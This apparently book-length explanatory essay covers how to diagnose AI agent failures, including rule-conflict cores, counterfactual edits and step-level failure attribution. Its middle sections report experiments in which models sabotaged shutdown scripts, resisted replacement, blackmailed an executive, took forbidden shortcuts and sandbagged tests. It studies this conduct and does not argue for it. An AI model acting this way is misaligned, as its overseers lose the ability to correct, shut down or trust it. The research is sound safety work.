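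In one example, a robot starts at the left end of a hallway and must visit a goal at the right end. It must stay out of a room called r5 whenever it senses a person, and it must always keep its camera on. The only way to the goal is through r5. If the robot senses a person all the time, it can move between the rooms on the left forever without breaking a safety rule, but it never reaches the goal. The minimal core consists of the starting position, the rule about r5 and the goal. An earlier method would have highlighted the safety rules as a block, including the irrelevant one about the camera.

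The rules for record 17 are also unrealisable, meaning that some possible record would leave the agent unable to comply. Without lines 3, 4 and 7 the rules don't conflict, and the agent could follow them for years if no old record was ever under legal hold or part of an open case. Testing on ordinary records wouldn't reveal the problem, but engineers could find it before an incident by using the solver to check whether such a record is possible. This is harder than checking one known record for a conflict, because the solver has to consider everything the environment might do.

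### The hitting-set rule

Every minimal correction shares at least one member with every minimal core. A set that shares a member with every set in a list is called a hitting set of that list. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023) state in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* that the minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores, and vice versa. According to *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012), researchers have rediscovered this relationship several times. The earliest version it cites is in Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems.

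If a change leaves some core untouched, that core still causes a conflict. If the change removes at least one line from every core, no core is left, so the remaining lines are consistent. Conversely, a set of lines that shares none with some correction lies within the lines that remain after that correction. Those lines are consistent, so the set can't be a core. If a set of lines has no conflict, removing everything outside it is a correction that shares no lines with it. A set that shares a line with every correction must therefore contain a conflict.

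To find the corrections for record 17, we pick one line from each core, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 6, 7}. Lines 1 and 3 are in both cores, so {1} and {3} are corrections. If we use neither, we need line 2 or 4 for the first core and line 6 or 7 for the second, which gives {2, 6}, {2, 7}, {4, 6} and {4, 7}.

We can also work backwards from these six corrections. Because {1} and {3} are corrections, every core must contain lines 1 and 3. A core must also share a line with each of the other four corrections, so it needs either lines 2 and 4 or lines 6 and 7. This gives the same two cores.

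In the file-deletion example, applying the same rule to the minimal sufficient sets {C} and {A, B} gives the preventing sets {A, C} and {B, C}, and applying it to the preventing sets gives back the sufficient sets.

### What an overseer misses with only one core

Suppose an overseer sees only {1, 2, 3, 4} and takes the obvious step of having the legal department lift the hold on record 17. The conflict in {1, 3, 6, 7} remains, so the agent must still both delete the record and keep it. Removing one of the record's two protections while leaving the deletion rule in place may also make another deletion more likely.

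You can't tell this from the core alone. Removing any one of its four lines resolves the conflict it describes, but only removing line 1 or line 3 resolves both. An easy check is to make the proposed change in the formal rules and run the solver again. If it still finds a conflict, there is at least one more core.

Even with a correct list of corrections, the overseer still has to work out how to rewrite a rule. One of the two smallest corrections is {1}, but withdrawing rule 1 would mean keeping every old record. Adding an exception, as in the care robot's rule, would be better. Rule 1 would then read "delete records older than 30 days unless they are under legal hold or belong to an open case." This resolves both conflicts and leaves the rule in force for all other records.

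### Why the list can be too long

The number of minimal cores can grow exponentially with the number of rules and facts. Suppose one rule requires an agent to delete a record once it has passed ten checks, another rule forbids the deletion, and two separate log entries confirm each check. These 22 lines contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal cores, each with 12 lines, because each core needs both rules and one of the two log entries for each check.

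However, there are only 12 minimal corrections. An engineer can withdraw either rule, or discard both entries for any one of the ten checks. So when the list of cores is too long, it's worth looking at the corrections. But ten unrelated pairs of contradictory rules have only ten cores and 1,024 minimal corrections, because each correction removes one rule from every pair.

Sometimes both lists are long. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, not all of which would fit. The goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections.

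To avoid checking every subset separately, tools use each result to rule out many others. Liffiton and Malik (2013), in *Enumerating Infeasibility*, describe a method called MARCO:

1. Choose a subset of the lines that the search hasn't yet ruled out.
2. If it contains a conflict, remove lines until it is a minimal core. Report the core and rule out every set that contains it.
3. If it has no conflict, add lines until any further line would cause one. The lines still outside form a minimal correction. Rule out every subset of the lines inside.
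4. Repeat until there are no subsets left.

The seven lines about record 17 have 128 subsets, of which 14 contain a conflict. MARCO covers all 128 subsets in eight rounds, one for each core and each correction, though each round takes several checks. CPMpy, a Python library for constraint problems, includes a version of MARCO that can list both the cores and the corrections.

MARCO reports cores as it finds them, so users can stop early. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* that a partial list can be valuable when finding every core is infeasible. But an overseer needs to know that the search stopped early, because a core it missed may make a proposed remedy fail. There is also no guarantee that MARCO has found the smallest core until it finishes.

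### Choosing what to report

Showing both cores is best for record 17, because two four-line lists are easy to read and let the overseer see that the record has two independent protections.

When there are hundreds of cores, investigators might report only the constraints that all the cores share. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) defines a critical constraint as one whose removal makes the whole set satisfiable, and notes that every core must contain it. Investigators can find all the critical constraints with one check per line, without listing the cores. For record 17, the critical constraints are lines 1 and 3, so the overseer learns that changing either of them can resolve both conflicts, while any change to lines 2, 4, 6 and 7 must deal with two conflicts. But "delete old records" and "record 17 is old" don't contradict each other, so explaining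 the conflict also requires an example of a full core. Sometimes the cores share no constraints, as in the file-deletion example.

A tool can also select conflicts according to what the user asks. Fouilhé and colleagues let people ask why a particular goal wasn't in the plan or what they would have to give up to include it. In their study, 65 people chose from fixed questions and received template answers, while 66 could type their own questions and received answers from a language model. The second group asked an average of 11 questions, compared with 23 in the first group, and found the explanations more helpful. But their plans scored 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure whether the model's summaries of the conflicts were correct, so the summaries could have left out the conflict that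 mattered.

When the same failure occurs in many cases, investigators can count how often each explanation appears. Canizales and colleagues use the hitting-set rule to list the minimal sets of concepts behind an image classifier's predictions, then combine the lists for many images into a histogram. They found that a few short explanations covered most of the images. If a records agent has thousands of conflicting records, investigators could count the conflicts in the same way to see whether legal holds or open cases cause more of them.

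The last option is to rank the cores by how hard they are to understand. Gamba and colleagues weight each constraint by its difficulty and look for the core with the lowest total weight. Suppose the overseer knows the case system well but not the rules on legal holds, so lines 2 and 4 have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. Then {1, 2, 3, 4} has a total weight of 8 and {1, 3, 6, 7} has a total of 4.

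Their program uses the hitting-set rule to find the lowest-weight core without listing every core. It finds the lowest-weight set that includes at least one rule from every correction found so far. If the rules in that set conflict, it is the lowest-weight core, because every core must also include a rule from each of those corrections. If they don't, the program uses the set to find a new correction and tries again.

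### When a larger core is easier to follow

The common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to understand also appears in work on cores, including *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) and *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026).

Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample from Sudoku in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*. Two explanations show why a cell must contain a 6. One uses four facts (numbers already in the grid) and three constraints, such as "no number appears twice in this row". The other uses eight facts and one constraint. The second is larger, with nine elements instead of seven, but they consider it easier to understand. The reader only has to look at one rule and see which number is missing.

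They then asked 30 people to compare pairs of explanations, and used the answers to learn how much weight each person gave to different kinds of facts and constraints. On a new puzzle, they chose between the smallest explanation and the one that best fitted their learned preferences. The table shows how often the participants chose each, and in the remaining cases they had no preference.

| Comparisons used for learning | Chose the smallest | Chose the learned one |
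|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 25% |
| 50 | 13% | 73% |

After 30 comparisons, participants already chose the learned explanations 71% of the time. With an older learning method, they chose the learned explanations 39% of the time and the smallest ones 43% of the time, even after 50 comparisons. Size is therefore a reasonable criterion when nothing is known about the reader, but a poor one once a good method has learned what the reader prefers. The study measured which explanations people liked, not whether they understood them better, and results from Sudoku players may not apply to auditors reading a retention policy.

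Dividing a core into steps can also make it easier to understand. To explain why a conclusion follows, Gamba and colleagues add its opposite to the rules and look for a core. If we add "record 17 is not deleted" to the seven lines and find a core that contains lines 1 and 3, those two lines explain why the agent must delete the record. If we add "record 17 is deleted", lines 2 and 4 can explain why the agent must not. The overseer then reads two steps of two lines each and sees that their conclusions contradict each other, instead of working out how four lines interact.

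### Choosing a flattering explanation

The two cores for record 17 are equally small, so always reporting the smallest doesn't settle which one the overseer sees. Suppose the agent deletes the record and the company has to explain the deletion to a court. If the legal department writes the report, it may prefer {1, 3, 6, 7}, which doesn't mention the department's own hold. The team that runs the case system may prefer {1, 2, 3, 4}. Either report would be true and minimal but leave out half of the problem. The same choice arises when several circuits inside a network each reproduce the same behaviour.

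*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) argues that several explanations can help when everyone has the same goal, because the provider can choose the most useful one. When interests differ, the provider has an incentive to choose the one that suits it best.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study cherry-picking in explanations of the form "you would have been accepted if…". They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the criterion the provider really uses. Ties need a fixed rule, since otherwise the provider can choose freely among the tied explanations.

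A provider can also choose the criterion after seeing the results. In one of their examples, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The explanation with the fewest changes is that she would have been accepted as a man earning €28,000. A bank that wants to hide its reliance on gender can say it prefers the explanation with the smallest total distance between the real and hypothetical applicants, which is a common criterion. The explanation then becomes that she would have been accepted as a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

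Auditors have little chance of detecting that a provider has avoided certain explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, but avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, and would have found a better explanation in only eight of the first 100. The researchers therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection.

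Auditors are in a better position when the explanation is a conflict between written rules. If they have the formal rules and a complete search is feasible, they can list every core themselves and see what the company left out. If there are too many cores to list, the company should have to commit to a ranking and a tie-breaking rule before any incident. Auditors also need the original instructions, because if the company leaves line 6 out of the formal version, even a complete list will contain only one core.

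## Finding the smallest change that prevents the failure

Investigators can find out why an agent broke one rule and not another by rerunning the failing case with small changes. They look for the smallest change that prevents the failure and infer the cause from that change. If the agent that deleted record 17 keeps the record once an engineer adds the instruction "look up legal holds first", it probably didn't look up legal holds in the original run.

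The altered facts form a preventing set. The change should be small. Rewriting the whole prompt might also save the record, but the engineer wouldn't know which sentence had mattered.

### Closest and plausible changes

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, give the standard formula for a machine-learning model, which comes from Wachter and colleagues. A program looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

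ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

Here x is the original input, h(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, and y′ is the output the investigator wants instead. ℓ is large if the output is still wrong, θ is the distance between the two inputs, and C sets how much that distance counts.

Which change is smallest depends on how θ measures distance. The warehouse robot from the section on sufficient inputs keeps driving if its score, 4 × laser + 3 × camera + 2 × sonar + 1 × infrared − 5, is above 0. All four readings were 1 when it drove into the cable, so its score was 5, and any change that lowered the score by at least 5 would have stopped it.

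| What should be as small as possible | A closest change that stops the robot |
|---|---|
| The number of readings changed | The camera and the sonar both fall to 0 |
| The sum of the changes | The laser falls to 0 and the camera to 0.67 |
| The straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) | The laser falls to 0.33, the camera to 0.5, the sonar to 0.67 and the infrared to 0.83 |

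All three answers are correct, but an engineer who saw only the second would probably inspect the laser scanner. The third attributes part of the failure to every sensor.

The closest change is sometimes impossible. If the sensors only report a clear obstacle or a clear path, a laser reading of 0.33 could never occur. Many researchers therefore require x′ to belong to a set of plausible inputs. This set can be limited to regions where the training data are dense. Kuhl and colleagues are stricter and accept only examples from the training data. The requirement matters most for images, where changes too slight for a person to see can correct a classifier's answer without revealing anything useful about the mistake.

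### Which changes help people

Kuhl and colleagues tested both kinds of change in an online game. Players fed imaginary aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a hidden rule determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, the game showed players a choice that would have led to a better result. One group saw the closest such choice, and the other saw a plausible one from the training data.

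Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible examples to help more, because they show players what the data look like. But among the 74 players whose data passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest changes had significantly larger packs by the last two of the 12 rounds. The groups didn't differ in how useful they found the feedback or in how well they could name the plants that mattered. The researchers suggest that the closest changes were easier to relate to the player's own choice. They also note that players had no background knowledge about aliens that would make one diet seem more plausible than another.

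People behave differently when they know the subject matter. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread, so that the network would read them correctly. Three of the four computer methods they compared made much smaller edits than the students did. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes, and they edited less than the others but still more than those three methods.

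The students' edits also made the digits more typical. The network's average confidence in the correct answer was 0.94 for their versions, compared with 0.62 for the method that only minimises the change. In a smaller trial with sketches, a network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the computer methods that found a correction changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

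This doesn't prove that rotor blades better explain the network's mistake. The students apparently couldn't see the network's new answer while editing, so they couldn't tell when they had changed enough. Their edits show what a helicopter should look like, whereas the pixel changes show how little it took to alter this network's answer.

The two studies are compatible. Anyone can understand a small change such as two leaves becoming three, but not a faint change to scattered pixels. It makes sense for an overseer to look for the smallest change measured in units that people recognise, which for a prompt usually means whole instructions.

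### The shutdown experiments

The result of editing instructions can be hard to interpret, even though the editing itself is easy. Experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down have led to a long argument about how to interpret such edits.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models a short list of maths problems on an isolated computer. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they saw a notice that running the command again would shut the computer down. A model could run the command anyway and leave the task unfinished, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 early runs. Some OpenAI models still did so even when instructed to "allow yourself to be shut down".

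Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment to find out why. In their version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an immediate shutdown would prevent it from finishing. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| They warn that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
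| They say that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The instructions that worked for Gemini also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, with or without the threat of being wiped and replaced. Both also complied every time when the request came after the task. By the rule of three, the failure rate in any one of these conditions is probably below 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model.

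Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), had less reassuring results from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding the instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished left its rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

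Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models resisted up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording increased Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%, while Thorstad's figures show a decrease. The instruction's placement may explain this discrepancy.

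### Two measures of compliance

DeepMind's team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the command that shut the computer down, whereas Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model managed to interfere with the shutdown.

| What the model does after the notice | DeepMind's measure | Palisade's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the command immediately | Complied | Did not resist |
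| Looks at the shutdown script, then runs the command | Did not comply | Did not resist |
| Submits the answers it has so far | Did not comply | Did not resist |
| Disables the script and continues | Did not comply | Resisted |

In most of the 93% of runs that didn't count as compliant, Gemini tried to submit early, save its work or read the scripts rather than sabotage the shutdown. When instructed to allow shutdown, Gemini complied in every run of Palisade's early tests but in only 84% of DeepMind's. DeepMind's stricter measure probably explains much of the difference.

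However, DeepMind's stricter measure can't explain why its clearest instructions worked every time and Palisade's didn't, since a stricter measure makes perfect compliance harder to reach. The wording must matter too. When DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own version of the experiment, those prompts were also less effective than DeepMind's. A participant in a one-week research project run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, made the opposite comparison by testing prompts modelled on DeepMind's with Palisade's code and looser measure. In that test, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none with the DeepMind-style prompts.

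The results also depend on which models are tested. In Palisade's study, much of the resistance that remained with clearer instructions came from Grok 4, which DeepMind's team didn't test. Thorstad argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

DeepMind's successful edit also wasn't minimal, because it both stated which instruction took precedence and told the model to keep running the command. The team had added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing at all as a way of accepting a shutdown. Palisade doesn't count doing nothing as resistance. Finding out which part prevents sabotage would require testing each one separately.

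### Whether the missing instruction was the cause

DeepMind's team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour more simply than a survival drive. The model is told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which takes priority. The resistance disappears if the prompt specifies the priority or if the instructions don't conflict. Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but considered this experiment too sensitive to wording to measure one.

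*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a rule of thumb: if clarifying the priorities removes a behaviour, ambiguity probably caused it.

Critics reply that an instruction can suppress a tendency without removing it. A model may work out that staying on would help it finish its task, yet allow itself to be shut down because it gives more weight to an explicit order. In that case, the order prevents only the behaviour it covers. The model could still take other harmful steps to complete its task, and developers can't prohibit every such step in advance.

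The critics are right that a successful edit identifies a set of changes that would prevent the failure, but not the motive behind it. In Mackie's example of a house fire, a well-placed sprinkler would have prevented the damage, but we can't infer what started the fire from its absence. Similarly, an order to put shutdown first would stop a model from resisting shutdown whether it was confused, determined to finish its task or trying to survive, as long as the order outweighed the motive.

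DeepMind's control experiment is better evidence because it removes the unfinished task without adding an order about precedence. It leaves in place anything that would threaten a model that valued survival for its own sake, and all three models shut down. But a model that resisted only to finish its task would also shut down once it had finished. The control therefore counts against the models valuing survival as an end in itself, but not against their valuing it as a means, which is what many of the critics worry about.

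The wipe-and-replace test could have missed a survival motive, because the instructions were already producing full compliance and may have been strong enough to hide one. In Palisade's early experiments, which used weaker instructions, telling models that they would "never run again" substantially increased resistance in every model tested. That fits a survival motive, although the dramatic wording could also have made a model think it was in a story. A fairer test would add the wipe-and-replace threat to the instructions that produced 84% compliance, because a further drop would be visible there.

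Another experiment shows that strong factors can hide weaker ones. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company in Myanmar whose product was used for mass surveillance. The model disclosed the surveillance to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical concerns from the company's files reduced this to 35%, and the rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several concerns together. Moving the company to Sweden made no difference on its own but reduced disclosure once some of the other concerns were gone, so testing the country alone would have wrongly ruled it out as a factor.

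The dispute is partly about which motives are dangerous. One side worries mainly about models that carry goals of their own from one task to the next. They argue that if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can limit those goals with further instructions. The other side replies that almost any goal gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown, so the problem would return with each new task. Telling a model in general terms to respect the user's intentions, without mentioning shutdown, would help to test this. One critic predicted that this wouldn't be enough to stop the model from avoiding shutdown.

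### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Experiments can separate the explanations better if they vary the motive while keeping the instructions equally clear or equally unclear.

| Change to the experiment | If the model is confused | If it wants to finish the task | If it values survival in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that shutdown comes first | Resistance stops | Stops if the order outweighs the motive | Stops if the order outweighs the motive |
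| Ask for shutdown after the task | Stops | Stops | Continues unless the request outweighs the motive |
| Keep the rules clear, but make it impossible to finish without breaking them | No change | Rises | No change |
| Keep the rules unclear, but threaten to wipe the model | No change | No change | Rises |

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made the change in the third row. They gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an authorised route and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Each version had 210 runs.

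| Rule about the shortcut | Authorised route | Does the shortcut help? | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Open | Yes | 4 |
| Vague | Open | Yes | 14 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes | 37 |
| Permitted | Open | Yes | 17 |
| Permitted | Open | No | 1 |

Vague rules led to more shortcuts, as DeepMind's explanation predicts. But blocking the authorised route had a larger effect, even though the rule against the shortcut was just as clear. Models also rarely took a permitted shortcut that didn't help them. Confusion about the rules can't explain these differences, so some models break clear rules to finish a task. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases across all versions of the experiment, so this tendency isn't equally strong in every model.

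A follow-up with those two models illustrates the critics' point. When the authorised route was blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, and a reminder of the policy reduced this to four. The main experiment shows that the blocked route gave the models a reason to break the policy, but an investigator who tested only the reminder might conclude that they had misunderstood it. Most of these shortcuts had nothing to do with survival, so the results don't settle what caused the resistance in Palisade's experiment.

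Testing for survival as an end in itself is harder. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement, with the same performance figures. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when answering as that system, but recommended replacing it when answering as the replacement. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases.

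One version of Qwen3-30B did so in 77% of cases, and still in 32% when its instructions told it to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining cases as evidence that the bias is more than a failure to follow instructions. But the model may simply be bad at following that instruction, so its disobedience doesn't prove that it had a motive. The inference from DeepMind's successful edit has the same weakness, since a model can obey an instruction despite having a motive not to.

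The models may also have been arguing for whichever side they were assigned. The researchers' comparison with a neutral judge doesn't test this, because a neutral judge has no side to argue for. A more informative comparison would have the model represent one of two competing products that aren't AI systems. If its recommendations were equally one-sided, the bias would have little to do with survival.

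Critics of DeepMind's conclusion also cite an experiment by Anthropic in which models threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Most of the models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities, which an unfinished task can't explain. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenario left harmful action as the only way to preserve the model's goals, and that models sometimes argued from the company's interests instead of their own. It concludes that such experiments can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to other goals from simpler reactions to the scenario.

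More than one explanation may be correct. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied unauthorised behaviour by 23 models in 11 test environments. Strategic features of the situation, those that would matter to a model pursuing a goal, explained about as much of the behaviour as non-strategic features.

### Checking what an edit really changed

One way to answer the critics is to remove the source of confusion without ordering the model to behave differently. Kroiz and colleagues tried this on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They told the model "we want to determine whether you can be deployed" and gave it a file stating that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have some abilities removed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly full marks. Its reasoning suggested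 it often thought the user wanted a low score.

The researchers removed the sentence about deployment, lengthened the file and moved the description of a high score's consequences into a list of past changes at the bottom. The share of runs with low scores fell to 4.2% for R1, and from 31.6% to zero for o3. Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the sandbagging.

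These edits contain no instruction to score well, so they avoid the main objection to the shutdown result. But they changed more than the user's apparent wishes. They also put the consequences at the end of a longer file, with a note that they had been moved there so that models wouldn't see them during the test. A model motivated by deployment might have missed the threat or given it less weight. Singh and colleagues consider edits to the prompt or environment their most effective way to test explanations, but warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed.

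The number of words altered is therefore a poor measure of the size of a change. A better test of the sandbagging explanation would remove only the sentence about deployment and leave the threat where it was. If the low scores disappeared, confusion would be the likely cause. If they continued until the researchers moved the threat, the model would probably be responding to the consequences.

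## Finding the step where a long run went wrong

An agent may take fifty steps before it deletes an archive, and an engineer needs to know which of them to examine. Editing the prompt can show what would have prevented the deletion, but not which step went wrong. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution. They have mostly studied it in teams of language-model agents that fail at ordinary tasks, such as answering questions from the web, but investigators can use the same methods on unsafe actions.

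### The decisive error

The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this target and Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which experts marked the decisive step and the agent that took it.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) formally define the decisive error in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step i qualifies if replacing its action with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps unchanged, and letting the agents continue from there produces a run with Z = 0. The decisive error is the earliest qualifying step. Each qualifying step is a preventing set with one element.

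*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16, another compared the two lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error is step 16, because the ranking from step 12 was correct and step 19 only repeated the result.

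The definition works well here because there was one mistake with one obvious correction. It assumes that a single correction is always enough and that the corrected run has a definite outcome. If the agents behave differently from run to run, they might succeed in only 70% of reruns after step 16 is corrected, and the definition doesn't specify what share would be enough.

### Two runs that the definition handles badly

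Suppose an agent adds a company's archive to a nightly purge service's list at step 3, then deletes the archive directly at step 7. As in the deleted-file example, correcting only one of these steps doesn't save the archive, because the other still destroys it. The smallest preventing set is {step 3, step 7}, so the run contains two clear mistakes but no decisive error.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, extend the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This doesn't help in the archive case, because neither correction improves the outcome on its own. Their program corrects the steps cumulatively from the start of the run and credits each step with the improvement it adds. In the archive case, the outcome would improve only at step 7, so that step would get all the credit only because it is the later of the two corrections.

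An example from Wang and colleagues has a similar problem. A team of agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third agent made up an answer from them at step 12. The researchers identify step 12 as the point where the run went wrong, because correcting it helped most. An engineer who fixed only that agent would still have a coordinator that passes on incomplete information.

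In other runs, correcting any one of several steps would prevent the failure. Suppose the agent misreads the archive's label as "temporary" at step 2, skips a backup at step 4, ignores a warning at step 6 and deletes the archive at step 8. Correcting any of these steps would save the data. Under the definition, the answer is step 2 because it is the earliest. Liao and colleagues take this convention from the benchmark. It gives researchers a single answer to score, but step 6 may be the better place for a repair, since an agent that heeds warnings would also be safer after other misreadings.

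The earliest step also depends on what counts as a correction. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows any "feasible corrective action", even if the original action wasn't a mistake. At step 1, the agent could have asked the user which folders to keep, and that would also have saved the archive. Under this definition, the first step would be the decisive error in a great many runs. The experts who labelled Who&When evidently used a narrower definition, because *ReCast* reports that always guessing the first step matched their label in only 16% of the shorter runs and 2% of the longer ones.

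Those experts decided by judgement, without rerunning anything. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Broke the System?* that people who label such runs often disagree. A method's accuracy on this benchmark therefore measures how often it agrees with the experts, and some of its "errors" may be defensible answers.

### Naming the step from the record alone

The approach that takes the least effort is to give a language model the record of the run and ask which step was decisive. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs. Automatically generated teams of agents produced 126 of them, averaging about nine steps, and hand-built teams produced the other 58, averaging about 52. When the benchmark appeared in May 2025, the best accuracy at naming the exact step was 14.2%. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy at the time was around 15% for runs of ten steps and almost zero for runs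 of nearly a hundred.

Later in 2025, the GraphTracer method reached 44% on the shorter runs and 28% on the longer ones, according to Liao and colleagues. By late 2026, several methods had roughly tripled the original 14.2%.

| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Not given separately | Not given separately | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
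| Wang and colleagues, who also supply the correct answer | 53.2% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |

Better models explain little of the progress. Deng and colleagues reached 52.7% with their program, but only 17.9% when they asked the same model to read the whole record and name the step. Their program first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follows suspected errors through that map. Jin and colleagues instead train a small network on a language model's internal activity as the model processes the record.

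In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (November 2026) reported a method that starts from the final result and selects only the steps connected to it. In four comparisons, it was two to three percentage points more accurate than the best competing method and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. Two of the comparisons used a newer collection whose runs average 156 steps.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers insert a known error into each run. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on it, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. But inserted errors seem easier to find. When Deng and colleagues just asked the model to read the whole record, it was right 69.7% of the time on Who&When Pro and 17.9% of the time on the original benchmark. The lower figures are probably a better guide to accidental failures.

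A method that names the wrong step may still come close to the right one. The simple method named a step within three steps of the labelled one in 68.5% of the original runs, compared with 71.7% for the full program by Deng and colleagues. Both rates are less impressive than they sound, because a margin of three steps on either side covers most of a nine-step run.

Xia and colleagues found that when methods identified the wrong agent, it was often one that retrieves or verifies information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. These agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so a result that identifies one may be correct. Before accepting it, the investigator should check what information the agent had received.

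The best methods for identifying the faulty step from a run's record are wrong about half the time, so the step they identify is a hypothesis to test. Even methods based on whether correcting a step would have helped usually have a language model judge this instead of rerunning the agents.

### Replacing a step and rerunning the rest

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run by changing it. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step. The program inserts each correction, reruns everything after it and checks the final result. If any correction leads to success, the step counts as responsible, and the program keeps the successful correction that changes the step least.

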